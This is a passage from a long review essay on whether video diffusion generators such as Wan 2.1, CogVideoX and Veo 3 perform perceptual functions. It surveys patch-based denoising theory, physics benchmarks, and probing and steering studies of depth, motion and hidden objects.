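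This argument extends to depth only if depth affects the pixels. If a camera moves sideways, a post two metres away shifts across the picture twice as far as a post four metres away. A denoiser that ignored relative depth would put one of the posts in the wrong place, raising its error. But if everything were twice as large and twice as far away, and the camera moved twice as far, the clip would look exactly the same. Distinguishing between two scenes therefore helps a network denoise only if the difference shows up in the video. Denoising a single still shot with a caption may require very little depth information, whereas denoising footage from a camera circling a statue requires a good deal.

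When the system generates a new clip, the grid starts as pure noise, with no recording underneath. On this first pass the network relies almost entirely on the caption, so the objection about direction is right about that pass. On later passes the grid holds a half-formed clip, and the same network, with the same weights, estimates what the clean version would look like, which is a perceptual sort of task even though the scene does not exist.

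### Blending stored examples

The same arithmetic also supports a much less impressive account of the denoiser, in which it only combines stored training examples. Suppose +1 and −1 are the only two examples in a training set, rather than two kinds of scene. The best estimate is still tanh(xₜ/s²), but it is now an average of the two stored examples, weighted by how well each fits the reading.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains what happens when the training set is finite, as real ones are. A denoiser with the lowest possible error on such a set would compare the noisy picture with every training picture and output a weighted average of them. As the picture moves towards one example, that example's weight grows, which pulls the picture closer still, until the result is an exact copy of a training picture. Such a denoiser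 would be a lookup table like Block's, but with a more complicated way of choosing the entry.

Real generators make pictures unlike any in their training sets, so they must fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli proposed that two limitations explain how convolutional networks fall short. Because these networks apply the same small filters all over a picture, each output pixel depends only on the patch around it, and the network mostly has no information about where that patch is. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser with these two limitations. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch of the same size from anywhere in any training picture, then moves the pixel towards a weighted blend of those patches' centres. The result is a mosaic whose parts can match different training pictures.

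The simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser could produce only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the limited denoiser can produce an enormous number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by using it and trained networks to generate pictures from the same starting noise, then comparing the results one by one. The networks had learned from small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. The median r², roughly the share of the variation between pixels that the theory accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the network and the pictures. They had to take only the patch size at each stage, which shrinks as the noise falls, from the trained networks.

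For these networks, the theory nearly refutes the idea that making new and plausible pictures requires recognising what is in them. A shirt can appear without anything in the process representing a shirt. But in both the theory's pictures and the networks', shirts sometimes have three sleeves and trousers three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture forms without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. Although the mosaic works without perceptual functions, it lacks the capability that premise 1 describes.

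The theory did less well when Kamb and Ganguli compared it with a network that also had attention. On 100 pictures, its median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a pure memoriser. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the theory's mosaic, often by separating the object from the background and smoothing the latter. Separating an object from its background is one of the functions on the list for human vision, so something like perception might be at work in the part of the picture that the theory misses.

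### Patches and whole pictures

The mosaic theory is hard to dismiss as a fact about convolutional networks, even though most video generators are transformers, which have attention. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, examined how the outputs of several image diffusion models depended on their inputs, and concluded that denoising patch by patch explains a significant part of how they generalise. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, traced the reliance on nearby pixels to the training pictures. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so even the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional design, relies mostly on a pixel's neighbourhood. The same correlations would also favour relying on nearby pixels in a transformer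 trained on those pictures.

Hunt and colleagues found that their version of the patch theory predicted individual pictures from diffusion transformers, and from convolutional networks with attention, with r² values around 0.9. The agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the training set and then slowly declined. They also worked out that a patch-based denoiser merely copies if the noisy patch carries more information about which training picture it came from than the logarithm of the number of training pictures, which is about 16 bits for 50,000 pictures. Small or noisy patches carry less than that, so they fit many training pictures, and the denoiser blends those pictures into something new.

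The declining agreement means that transformers go on to learn something the patches leave out. Experiments in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggest what this might be. The experiments restricted attention in two trained image transformers so that each patch could draw directly only on patches within a certain distance. In DiT-XL, this changed the network's estimates most at about the same noise level where telling the network what to draw did. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, both effects were concentrated near the start, when the picture was almost pure noise.

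Zhang and colleagues also added noise to finished pictures and had the networks remove it without a label or caption. Up to a certain noise level, the networks restored the picture's subject. Above that level, they often produced a picture of something else. Networks with restricted attention also had sharp thresholds, which approached those of the full networks as the researchers widened the attention windows. Information can still spread between windows through successive layers, so the experiment may understate how much distant context matters. It may also overstate this, because the researchers did not retrain the restricted networks, which might have learned to work with less distant context.

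*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, proves a theorem about why the two should coincide. In a training set of zebras and leopards, for example, stripes in one corner predict stripes in the opposite corner because both depend on the species. The researchers assume that, in general, knowing the class removes at least a fixed fraction of the extra information that distant parts of the picture give about a patch, beyond what its surroundings give. Distant parts add little when the noise is low, because the patch's surroundings already reveal the class, or when it is very high, because not even the whole picture does. They can matter only in between, while the picture is settling into one class or another. This is what happened in the grid of +1s and −1s.

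The assumption seems plausible for species, but it fails for some properties, such as whether the number of objects in a picture is odd or even, which can't be determined from any one part of the picture. As a partial check, Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3 descriptions of 64 scenes. The descriptions reduced the difference between restricted and full attention by 21 to 24 per cent, and longer ones had a larger effect.

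All this work is on still images. It suggests that a denoiser can fill in much of the texture from local patches but needs evidence from the whole image to determine what it shows. Occlusion in video would be a good test of this difference. If a dog is hidden behind a van for 30 frames, how it should look when it reappears depends on patches from more than a second earlier. A purely local denoiser whose patches shrink as the noise falls might connect the two moments early in denoising, when its patches are large and only rough shapes and colours are visible. It should therefore generate a dog of the right colour but often with its spots in the wrong places. A generator that reliably preserves the spots must carry fine detail across the gap, which a denoiser cannot do with small patches alone.

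### Asking a generator to do vision tasks

If a generator performs perceptual functions, it might be possible to get it to display them. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They gave it a photograph as the first frame of a video and an instruction, such as to turn every edge into a black outline and fade everything else to white. Video models are not explicitly trained to do any of the tasks they tested except removing noise.

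The edge detection test used 50 photographs. Veo 3 generated ten videos from each, and only the best result was kept. It scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialised system, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and spurious edges. Veo 3 was unfairly penalised for outlining leaves and tyres that the human annotators had not traced, but it also had an unfair advantage because its best attempt was selected by comparison with the correct answer.

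Wiedemer and colleagues also asked the video model to cover each object in a different flat colour. On 50 easy photographs with one to three large objects, the best frame from ten videos scored 0.74. The score is the area shared by the coloured region and the real object, divided by the total area the two cover. This result was similar to that of Google's image editor Nano Banana and worse than that of a specialised system. The score fell to 0.66 when the instructions asked for a white background instead of a green one. The researchers suggest that green screens in the training videos may explain the difference. If so, the score partly reflects how familiar the format is to the model.

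A broader set of 62 tasks, each attempted twelve times, gave a rough idea of what else Veo 3 could do. It succeeded every time with a famous picture of black blotches in which people eventually see a Dalmatian. In another task, the camera zoomed in on a person and back out, and the original scene was still there in all twelve attempts. Veo 3 also moved the camera around an object in eleven of twelve attempts. A language model rewrites the prompts before Veo 3 receives them, and it probably solved some of the puzzles, such as the Sudoku. But it is hard to see how rewriting a prompt could supply an outline of a particular photograph.

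When asked for a depth map with darker colours for more distant points, Veo 3 could do little more than separate the foreground from the background. Its maps of which way surfaces faced were also inconsistent. Yet it had moved the camera round an object almost every time, which is hard to do without some information about the object's shape. Perhaps it could use such information to make a video but not convert it into an unfamiliar colour code. Wiedemer and colleagues treat all their scores as lower bounds for this reason. Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with a difference of as much as 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts in a task about completing symmetrical patterns.

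Further training largely removed the difficulty with depth in another generator, Wan 2.1. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it on 7,500 computer-generated clips of people to produce a depth map from a clean video in a single pass. On three standard tests, its depth estimates were off by an average of 9.3 per cent of the true distance, compared with 9.6 per cent for Depth Anything 3, a specialised system trained on 1.23 million videos. Adding about 600 synthetic clips reduced the error to 7.1 per cent. The best specialised system in the comparison, trained on some three million videos, had an error of 6.7 per cent. Versions for other tasks matched or beat many specialised systems at estimating surface orientation, finding the object that a phrase describes, and locating people's joints in three dimensions.

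Two comparisons suggest that much of this ability came from learning to generate video. When Wang and colleagues started from random weights instead of Wan's, the network barely learned. They also trained VideoMAE V2 on the same 7,500 clips. VideoMAE V2 is similar in size to the smaller version of Wan, but it had first learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. Its error was 15.4 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for the smaller Wan. The system trained on clips of people also worked on animals and robots.

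Wang and colleagues changed Wan's input, output and weights over 15,000 training steps. Wan may have learned to estimate depth during this training, helped by abilities it already had. To show that the original Wan estimates depth while it generates video, researchers would need to look inside it, as they have done with probes in other generators.

### Physics tests and vanishing objects

Some critics have inferred from failures in generated video that the relevant functions are missing. In *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the first Sora was at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, not to how it works. A physics engine updates a list of objects and then renders a view of them, but in Sora's videos people, animals and limbs appeared and disappeared, chairs levitated, and a basketball passed through the rim and exploded. Marcus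 concluded that Sora "knows only about pixels and image spaces, not objects".

The vanishing people are good evidence that the first Sora lacked a reliable capability to preserve objects, so premise 1 was false of it over a wide range of prompts. They are much weaker evidence about what Sora did internally. Even if preserving objects requires tracking them, a system that fails to preserve them may be tracking them badly rather than not at all. People, for example, can follow only about four dots moving among identical ones, so they fail with eight even though they can track objects.

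Zhang (2024), in *Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model*, also inferred missing components from inputs and outputs, using Immanuel Kant's account of how the mind organises experience. Zhang argues that Sora represents objects but lacks a law governing how they change across space and time, and that more training cannot supply one. This argument needs its own version of premise 2, because the absence of Kant's categories matters only if no system could make coherent videos without them.

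The philosopher Raphaël Millière took a position between OpenAI's and Marcus's in a 2024 essay, *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* He distinguished running a simulation, in which a system computes each state of a scene from the one before, from having internal states that represent properties of the scene, such as its three-dimensional layout. A denoiser that works on the whole clip at once does not seem to run a simulation in this sense, but it could still represent such properties, and Millière thought that studies of image generators made this plausible. His distinction considerably weakens Marcus's comparison with a physics engine, because human vision can detect that one thing is behind another without being a physics engine.

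A controlled experiment supports Marcus's side better than a collection of strange clips can. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos of simple shapes moving, colliding and falling, so they knew exactly what the training set contained. The models were almost perfect at speeds and sizes within the training range but made large errors outside it, and bigger models and more data did little to reduce those errors. One model had seen only red balls and blue squares, and when a test clip began with a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square.

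Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the closest training examples instead of learning general rules, and that they matched colour before size, speed or shape. That fits the blending account, and a model that lets a ball change shape has failed to preserve an object as well as made a mistake about physics. But colour predicted shape perfectly in that training set, which it doesn't in the world or in a large video collection. More varied training data helped in another of their experiments, which combined familiar objects in new arrangements. As the number of kinds of scene in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that looked physically wrong to human judges fell from 67 to 10 per cent.

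Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), uses real footage instead. They filmed 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, magnets and heat, each twice and from three angles. A model receives the beginning of a clip and generates the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real clips. A score of 100 per cent means the generated clip is as close to the real one as the two real takes are to each other. In the first results, the best model scored 29.5 per cent. Sora scored 10 per cent, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones.

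Scores have since risen considerably. In 2025, the developers of MAGI-1, an open video model, reported that it scored 56 per cent when given the first few seconds of footage and 30 per cent when given a single frame. The winning entry in a 2025 competition reached 62.6 per cent by using a separate model, V-JEPA 2, to steer the generator towards physically plausible videos. Because that score came from the two models together, it does not show that the generator alone had the necessary information.

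These results matter for using video generators as simulators, but they are only indirect evidence about whether the generators perform perceptual functions. A generated ball that rolls a little too far loses points on Physics-IQ even if it passes behind every obstacle correctly. Seeing a magnet clearly is also not enough to predict which way it will pull. In experiments around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues found that many students expected a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving, though their eyesight was fine. A generator that makes the same mistake could still be estimating depth and motion much as people do. Errors about which surface is in front, or whether a hidden object still exists, are stronger evidence against perceptual functions.

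### Making pictures without recognising them

An expert painter can normally say what is in a painting. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models are different, because training them to reproduce expert work can make them good at producing it without understanding it equally well. They compared language and image models with people. The models could outdo people at generating, but consistently did worse on tests of understanding, such as choosing the right option or answering questions about the output.

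For images, however, the comparison used different systems. Midjourney made the pictures, and separate models such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, interpreted them. CLIP's mistakes therefore cannot show what Midjourney does internally. A follow-up, *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem by testing the same language models on both tasks. The models were better at answering trivia questions than at judging whether answers were correct, which shows that the two abilities can differ within one network, though not that they do in vision.

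Researchers can test an image generator's recognition by adding noise to a picture and having the denoiser remove it twice, once with the caption "a dog" and once with "a cat". The network's answer is the caption that gives the smaller error. This works because the correct caption helps the denoiser remove the noise. Classifiers built this way can be fairly accurate, and some of their errors resemble human ones. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on more than 30 tasks, including some with pictures that the models had generated themselves. The models' accuracy depended on how similar the test pictures were to the kind they generate. Part of the apparent paradox may therefore come from asking a generator questions in a form it can't answer.

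In people too, good vision does not guarantee an ability to generate images. People with aphantasia cannot form mental images at will, although most recognise objects without difficulty. Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2021) asked 61 of them to draw photographs of rooms from memory. They drew fewer objects than people without aphantasia, but placed them about as accurately. When they could see the photographs, they copied them just as well.

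A patient known as C.K. had the opposite problem after a head injury. He could no longer recognise most objects by sight, but he could still imagine them and draw them from memory in detail. Later, he could not identify his own drawings. Behrmann, Winocur and Moscovitch, who described his case in 1992, concluded that imagery can survive severe damage to object recognition.

C.K. shows that a person can draw something without being able to recognise it, but he is weaker evidence against the claim that generating video requires perceptual functions. He had seen normally for years before the injury, and his drawings relied on what he had learned then. A diffusion model also depends on its input in a way that C.K.'s imagination did not. On every pass, it has to extract information from a half-formed clip before it can improve the clip, so a denoiser that could not do this with noisy images would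 never finish the video.

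## What has been found inside video generators

A denoiser has to extract information from a partly denoised clip to improve it, but we can't tell from this alone which information it extracts. It might estimate the distance of every surface, or use cruder clues. Researchers have tried to find out by training probes on the internal activity of image and video generators, and sometimes by changing that activity to see how the output changes.

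### How to look for a functional component

A transformer denoiser has a few dozen layers, or blocks, and each one computes a new list of numbers for every patch. In the smaller version of Wan 2.1, each list has 1,536 numbers. To look for a ball's speed in these lists, researchers run clips with known speeds through the network and record the lists. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers choose the weights that bring the total closest to the true speed, without changing the network.

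Researchers often report a probe's accuracy as R². A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better than always guessing the average speed scores 0, and a probe that does worse has a negative score.

With 1,536 weights and only 160 clips, a probe can fit any set of speeds exactly, even random ones, so researchers test it on clips they left out of training. Many also use ridge regression, which picks the weights w that minimise Σ(y − w·h)² + λ‖w‖², where y is a clip's true speed, h is its list of numbers and λ sets the penalty for large weights. Researchers can also shuffle the speeds among the clips and retrain the probe. If it still predicts the speeds of the left-out clips, something is wrong with the test.

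Even a valid probe may be reading something that was already easy to extract from the input, so researchers train a second probe on the input for comparison. The network computes its activity from the input, so the activity can't contain more information about the clip, but it can make that information easier to extract. The flat image on the retina, for example, contains information about distance that is hard to extract. If a linear probe can read a quantity from the activity but not from the input, the network has extracted it, which is what a perceptual function is supposed to do.

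Another possibility is that a probe trained only on balls rolling over wooden planks relies on something about the planks. Testing it on new scenes can rule this out, because a probe that relied on the planks should fail on a different floor.

Even a probe that passes all these tests does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Wan 2.1. Each block has several attention heads, which separately determine where a patch gets its information. Li and colleagues generated a clip of a bouncing basketball and examined the heads that connect patches to the word "basketball" in the prompt. In some heads, the attention clearly traced the ball's path through the clip. Yet when they switched off one group of these heads, the ball started from a slightly different place but followed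 the same path. Switching off another, fairly small group made the path collapse. Both groups contained readable information about the path, and only the intervention revealed the difference between them.

### Depth

This approach worked on still images first. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for a representation of depth in Stable Diffusion, which was trained without depth labels. They generated images in 15 denoising steps, used a separate model, MiDaS, to estimate depth in the finished images, and trained linear probes to predict those estimates from the denoiser's activations.

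At the last step, the probe's average error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on a network with random weights. The error had fallen to 0.53 by the fifth step, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. In one picture of a hotel room, the probe found the layout at step 5, while MiDaS could not find it in the partly denoised picture until step 11. A probe on the autoencoder did poorly at every step, so depth could not easily be read from the compressed picture itself.

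Chen and colleagues then shifted a picture's depth map by around 100 pixels horizontally and vertically, and during the first three steps they adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output matched the shifted map. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. The median difference between the new picture's depth and the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture. When they similarly changed how the network separated the main object from its background, the object moved. The changes were far from exact, but they show that Stable Diffusion uses this information to make pictures.

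Video generators also contain depth information. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran real footage through several of them and trained probes to estimate depth, the 3D position of each visible point, and the camera's position. The probe was a small transformer that could work out some of this by itself, so they trained the same probe on two other models for comparison: DINOv2, an image network that received each frame separately, and Fast3R, which had been trained directly on 3D data.

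On footage of large, cluttered scenes, the depth error was 0.32 for the larger version of Wan 2.1, 0.53 for DINOv2 and 0.51 for Fast3R. On footage of single objects, which had been part of Fast3R's training, Fast3R did slightly better than Wan. CogVideoX, an older generator, had a larger depth error than DINOv2 on both sets, so the ability to make videos does not guarantee good depth information. In every generator tested, the probes worked best on the middle layers and at an early noise level, though not the very first.

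These results concern what Wan extracts from real footage. They make it likely that Wan also estimates depth in clips it is still generating, since the same weights process both. Only an intervention like Chen's could show that those estimates affect the video it generates.

### Speed, direction and gravity

Unlike depth, which is at least partly visible in a single frame, motion can only be seen across multiple frames. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) looked for several properties of motion in three openly available generators: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. To know every quantity exactly, they used a physics simulator to make 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air under gravity of varying strength.

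Kneifl and colleagues encoded each video, added noise, and ran it once through the denoiser with an empty prompt and a clean first frame. They then trained ridge-regression probes on the denoiser's activity. Probes with shuffled labels scored about −0.06 on average, as expected. They also trained probes on the network's input, which consisted of the noisy latent and the first frame.

At the highest noise level, the noise had 10,000 times the power of the signal, and probes on the input did no better than chance. But probes on the activity of Wan and CogVideoX could read the rolling ball's speed and direction well. The signal is faint but still present, and the network can detect it by combining evidence from millions of numbers in the latent, much as the best denoiser did with the grid of +1s and −1s. Open-Sora needed a much cleaner input.

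With less noise, the probes on the input caught up with the probes on the generators' activity for speed and direction, but not for gravity. Measuring gravity requires the ball's position at three or more moments. If its height is 0, 5 and 8 at equally spaced times, it rises by 5 and then by 3, and the change of −2 gives the acceleration. A linear probe can't easily get this from the latent. Even at the lowest noise level, probes on the activity of all three generators scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher in R² than probes on the input for gravity and for the angle at which the ball set off.

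More surprisingly, gravity was easier to read from the patches around the ball than from the whole clip. Kneifl and colleagues averaged the activity over a small disc around the ball, covering 1 to 2 per cent of the patches, and compared this with averaging over all of them. At a medium noise level, the R² for gravity in Wan was 0.92 for the disc and 0.13 for the whole clip. Discs of the same size away from the ball gave worse results. In the collisions, however, averaging over all the patches worked better than the discs for reading the total momentum, which depends on both balls. The simulator supplied the position of each ball, so the probes did not have to find it.

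The network seems to combine information from the whole clip and store the result at the object. Patches from a single moment predicted gravity with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the same moment in the clean latent. Patches from before a collision also predicted the ball's speed afterwards, scoring 80 per cent as high as patches from after the collision in Wan, 57 per cent in CogVideoX and 51 per cent in Open-Sora. The denoiser has the later frames in its input, unlike a person watching the first ball approach, so the two probably estimate speed differently.

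### Testing the probes on new scenes

Kneifl and colleagues changed one feature of the videos at a time: the floor, the camera angle, the shape of the rolling object (a can instead of a ball) or the number of colliding balls (five instead of two). Applied unchanged to these videos, the probes did worse than guessing the average in 26 of 57 tests.

But most of the predictions still rose and fell with the true values, only on the wrong scale. After Kneifl and colleagues used ten videos from the new scene to correct the scale, without changing the probe's relative weights, the median R² rose to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.98 for both on the original scenes. Open-Sora's median was only 0.30, compared with 0.84 on the original scenes. Changing the camera angle hurt the predictions most.

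The corrected scores suggest that Wan and CogVideoX represent motion similarly across simple scenes, but they do not show that the same amount of activity always represents the same speed. Open-Sora's low score shows why this test matters, because a study without it would have found all three generators fairly similar.

### Changing the direction of a ball

To test whether the generators use this information, Kneifl and colleagues found 52 random starting points from which a ball rolled left and tried to make it roll right. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed the activity of one block in the direction that the probe associated with rolling right. The ball then rolled right in 45 per cent of clips from Wan, 35 per cent from CogVideoX and 31 per cent from Open-Sora. Prompting for a ball that rolls right worked less often, in 30 per cent of clips from Wan and under 5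 per cent from the others.

A push towards the left never made the ball roll right, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the network. But the pushes did some damage. All of these balls had originally rolled left, yet after a push towards the left, a tracking program still classified the ball as rolling left in 77 per cent of Wan's clips and only 33 per cent of Open-Sora's.

The intervention worked only when each patch got its own adjustment. Adding the same adjustment to every patch either had no reliable effect or ruined the video. Separate adjustments might specify where the ball should be in each frame rather than change a general representation of "rightward". The result is therefore stronger evidence that the network plans the ball's path than that it uses direction as a separate quantity. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer speed, momentum or gravity. For those quantities,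 the evidence shows only that the information is available, not that the generators use it.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, offer a possible reason why steering is so hard. They studied video encoders, which learn to represent videos but do not generate them. The encoders spread the direction of motion over dozens of dimensions of their activity. When Joseph and colleagues changed the activity along one of these dimensions, the direction they then read from the activity missed the target by more than 80 degrees on average, hardly better than the 90 degrees expected from guessing. Changing all of the dimensions together reduced the error to less than half a degree. Generators may work differently, but if they also spread direction over many dimensions, failing to steer a generator with one dimension would be weak evidence that the generator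 doesn't use it.

### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists test babies' expectations about hidden objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and seeing whether they look longer. Researchers have adapted the method for networks. *IntPhys*, a widely used set of videos, has possible and impossible versions of the same scene. In the impossible version, an object might disappear or change shape while hidden, or reappear in the wrong place.

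This kind of test first worked well on encoders. V-JEPA, an encoder from Meta, learns by predicting its own representation of missing parts of a video, so researchers can treat a large prediction error as surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) found that even a version with 115 million parameters was more than 85 per cent accurate. This result may be less surprising in a network that learns by prediction than it would be in a denoiser, which learns only to remove noise.

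Esmati, Nath and colleagues found in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) that denoisers also separate possible from impossible events. They ran the generator's sampling process backwards on real videos, from the clean latent to noise, and recorded the activity along the way. They trained linear probes on this activity to classify each video as possible or impossible. Averaged over two sets of videos, the accuracy was 81.27 per cent for the smaller Wan 2.1 and 71.36 per cent for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a version of V-JEPA's successor. Probes on the compressed input scored 50 per cent, which is chance.

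The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is unclear because these figures average accuracy over all of a network's blocks, and V-JEPA 2's weak early layers lower its average. Joseph and colleagues found that it performs near chance on *IntPhys* for about the first third of its layers, then rises sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent. On *IntPhys 2*, a harder set with realistic scenes and moving cameras, Esmati and colleagues found that the generators and encoders scored about the same, at roughly 55 to 68 per cent.

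In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) got yet another ranking, as the table shows. They tested several versions of the encoders V-JEPA and VideoMAE, along with one generator, LTX-Video. With a stronger probe, which could compare patches from different moments, V-JEPA ranked first on one set of videos and VideoMAE ranked first on the other, while LTX-Video ranked last on both. With a linear probe, LTX-Video ranked at or near the top.

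| Network | MVP, linear probe | MVP, stronger probe | *IntPhys 2*, linear probe | *IntPhys 2*, stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 64.7% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 91.9% | 31.4% | 73.9% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 83.0% | 49.7% | 48.4% |

The percentages in the table can't be compared directly with those from Esmati and colleagues, because the table uses stricter scoring. MVP consists of pairs of similar videos, and a network gets credit only if the probe classifies both correctly. For *IntPhys 2*, the probe must rate both possible versions of a scene above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. It had only 51 test scenes, so each is worth about two percentage points. These results don't show that one way of training a network is best for learning physics, because the ranking depends on the probe, the videos and the scoring.

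Punzo and colleagues also tested whether the probes relied on events by shuffling the frames of each video. LTX-Video's score on MVP with the stronger probe fell by 49 points, so the order of the frames mattered there. But one version of V-JEPA scored exactly as well on *IntPhys 2* with the frames shuffled, so its probe can hardly have been following objects through time.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how to get the activity. Esmati and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent when they ran the generator backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, although the 20-step version still reconstructed the video well. They concluded that the information depends on following the generator's path closely. Kneifl and colleagues simply added random noise, without following that path at all, and could still read a ball's speed almost perfectly. Perhaps judging whether an event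 is possible requires more delicate information than measuring speed does.

### Readable layers and influential layers

Esmati and colleagues next asked which blocks affect whether a generated video looks possible. They generated a video, then generated it again from the same starting noise while disrupting one block with random noise at every step. They then ran the new video backwards through the intact network and used their probes to measure how much less possible it seemed.

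In the smaller Wan 2.1, disruption had the largest effect in the first nine of the 30 blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5, but the probes had worked best around block 22. In LTX-Video, disrupting the early or late blocks had large effects and disrupting the middle ones had smaller effects, although the probes had worked well in the middle. Picking the layer where probes work best is therefore a poor way to find the most influential layer.

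One explanation is that early blocks compute the result and later blocks put it in a form that a linear probe can read. But damage to an early block also passes through every block after it, so a large effect is not surprising. The scoring may also mislead, because a probe trained on clean videos might classify a disrupted video as impossible just because it is blurry or distorted. The experiment shows which blocks the generator needs to make a normal-looking video, but it doesn't show that any block uses information about what is possible.

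In a more selective experiment on an encoder, Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention between patches close together in space and time, at the depth where physical information first became readable. The R² for direction of motion fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on *IntPhys* fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Accuracy at classifying still photographs barely changed, from 33.7 to 33.1 per cent, so general damage to the network did not cause these drops.

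They also found that the encoder stored the direction of motion almost entirely separately from the information that distinguishes possible from impossible events. A physics engine would use the same list of positions and velocities for both. The encoder instead seems to have a looser collection of representations that share some attention heads. Nobody knows whether video generators are organised this way, but the encoder is an example of a network that performs several of the functions of a physics engine without being built like one.

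### How a generator can represent motion and still get it wrong

A network can represent a ball's speed in every frame without containing anything that makes those speeds obey the laws of physics. Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes read the state of a scene but don't test whether the network follows the law that connects one state to the next.

Training does not reward a denoiser for correcting impossible events either. If it receives a noisy video of a ball stopping in mid-air, the best output is a clean video of the ball doing just that. To restore the video well, it may need to represent the ball's motion very accurately. When it generates a new video, however, it has no recorded motion to restore. It has to produce a path for the ball, and information about gravity is only one possible influence on that path.

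Li and colleagues examined how this choice goes wrong in the smaller Wan 2.1. In the first few of 50 denoising steps, the network has several candidate positions for the basketball in each frame, and it settles on one at around the fifth step. In one failed clip, the ball bounced in the air and then hung there. At the second step, the strongest candidate in frame 14 was a low, physically reasonable position. At the third step, the network settled on a higher position in frame 10, and a higher position became the strongest candidate in frame 14.

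Li and colleagues trace this to the way the network encodes position, which makes patches pay most attention to patches at the same place in other frames. Once the network settles the ball's position in one frame, it tends to place the ball closer to that position in the surrounding frames. This usually helps keep a video steady, but a falling ball should change position from frame to frame.

When they weakened this effect in the early steps, the model's score for physical common sense on a set of 343 prompts rose from 29 to 40 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 36 per cent, and the two together raised it to 42. The improvement supports their explanation, though most of the clips still failed. They did not probe this model for gravity, so the idea that it had the right physics and overrode it is an inference from the candidate positions. Still, the example shows how a generator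 could estimate motion well in a real video but fail to produce that motion in its own.

### What researchers have and have not tested

The evidence varies a great deal from one perceptual function to another.

| Function | Generators in which probes found it | Effect of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging depth | Stable Diffusion, Wan 2.1, Open-Sora 2.0, CogVideoX | Changed the layout of images in Stable Diffusion |
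| Separating the main object from the background | Stable Diffusion | Moved the object |
| Judging the direction of motion | Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5, Open-Sora 2.0 | Reversed a rolling ball in 31 to 45% of clips |
| Judging speed | Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5, Open-Sora 2.0 | No successful steering |
| Detecting impossible changes to hidden objects | Wan 2.1, CogVideoX, LTX-Video | Only general disruption of whole blocks |

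The functional conclusion now has good support for depth and the direction of motion, at least for these generators and fairly simple scenes. None of these studies probed a video generator for edges, for the grouping of separate patches into one object, or for which of two overlapping surfaces is in front. Huang and colleagues read the camera's position only from footage of still scenes, so they did not test whether a generator can separate camera motion from object motion. The studies also don't cover the leading commercial systems, because outside researchers can't examine their internal activity.

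The largest gap concerns hidden objects. Esmati and colleagues averaged the activity over every patch in a video before giving it to the probe, so their result could mean that the network represents an object while it is out of sight, or only that it detects a mismatch between what went behind the screen and what came out. Detecting a mismatch might be enough for a denoiser, which processes the whole clip at once. To test whether the network represents hidden objects, researchers could generate videos in which two differently marked dogs pass behind a van, and train a probe on the patches showing the van to identify which dog is behind which part of it. They could then swap that information in the network's activity and see whether the dogs come out in each other's places.

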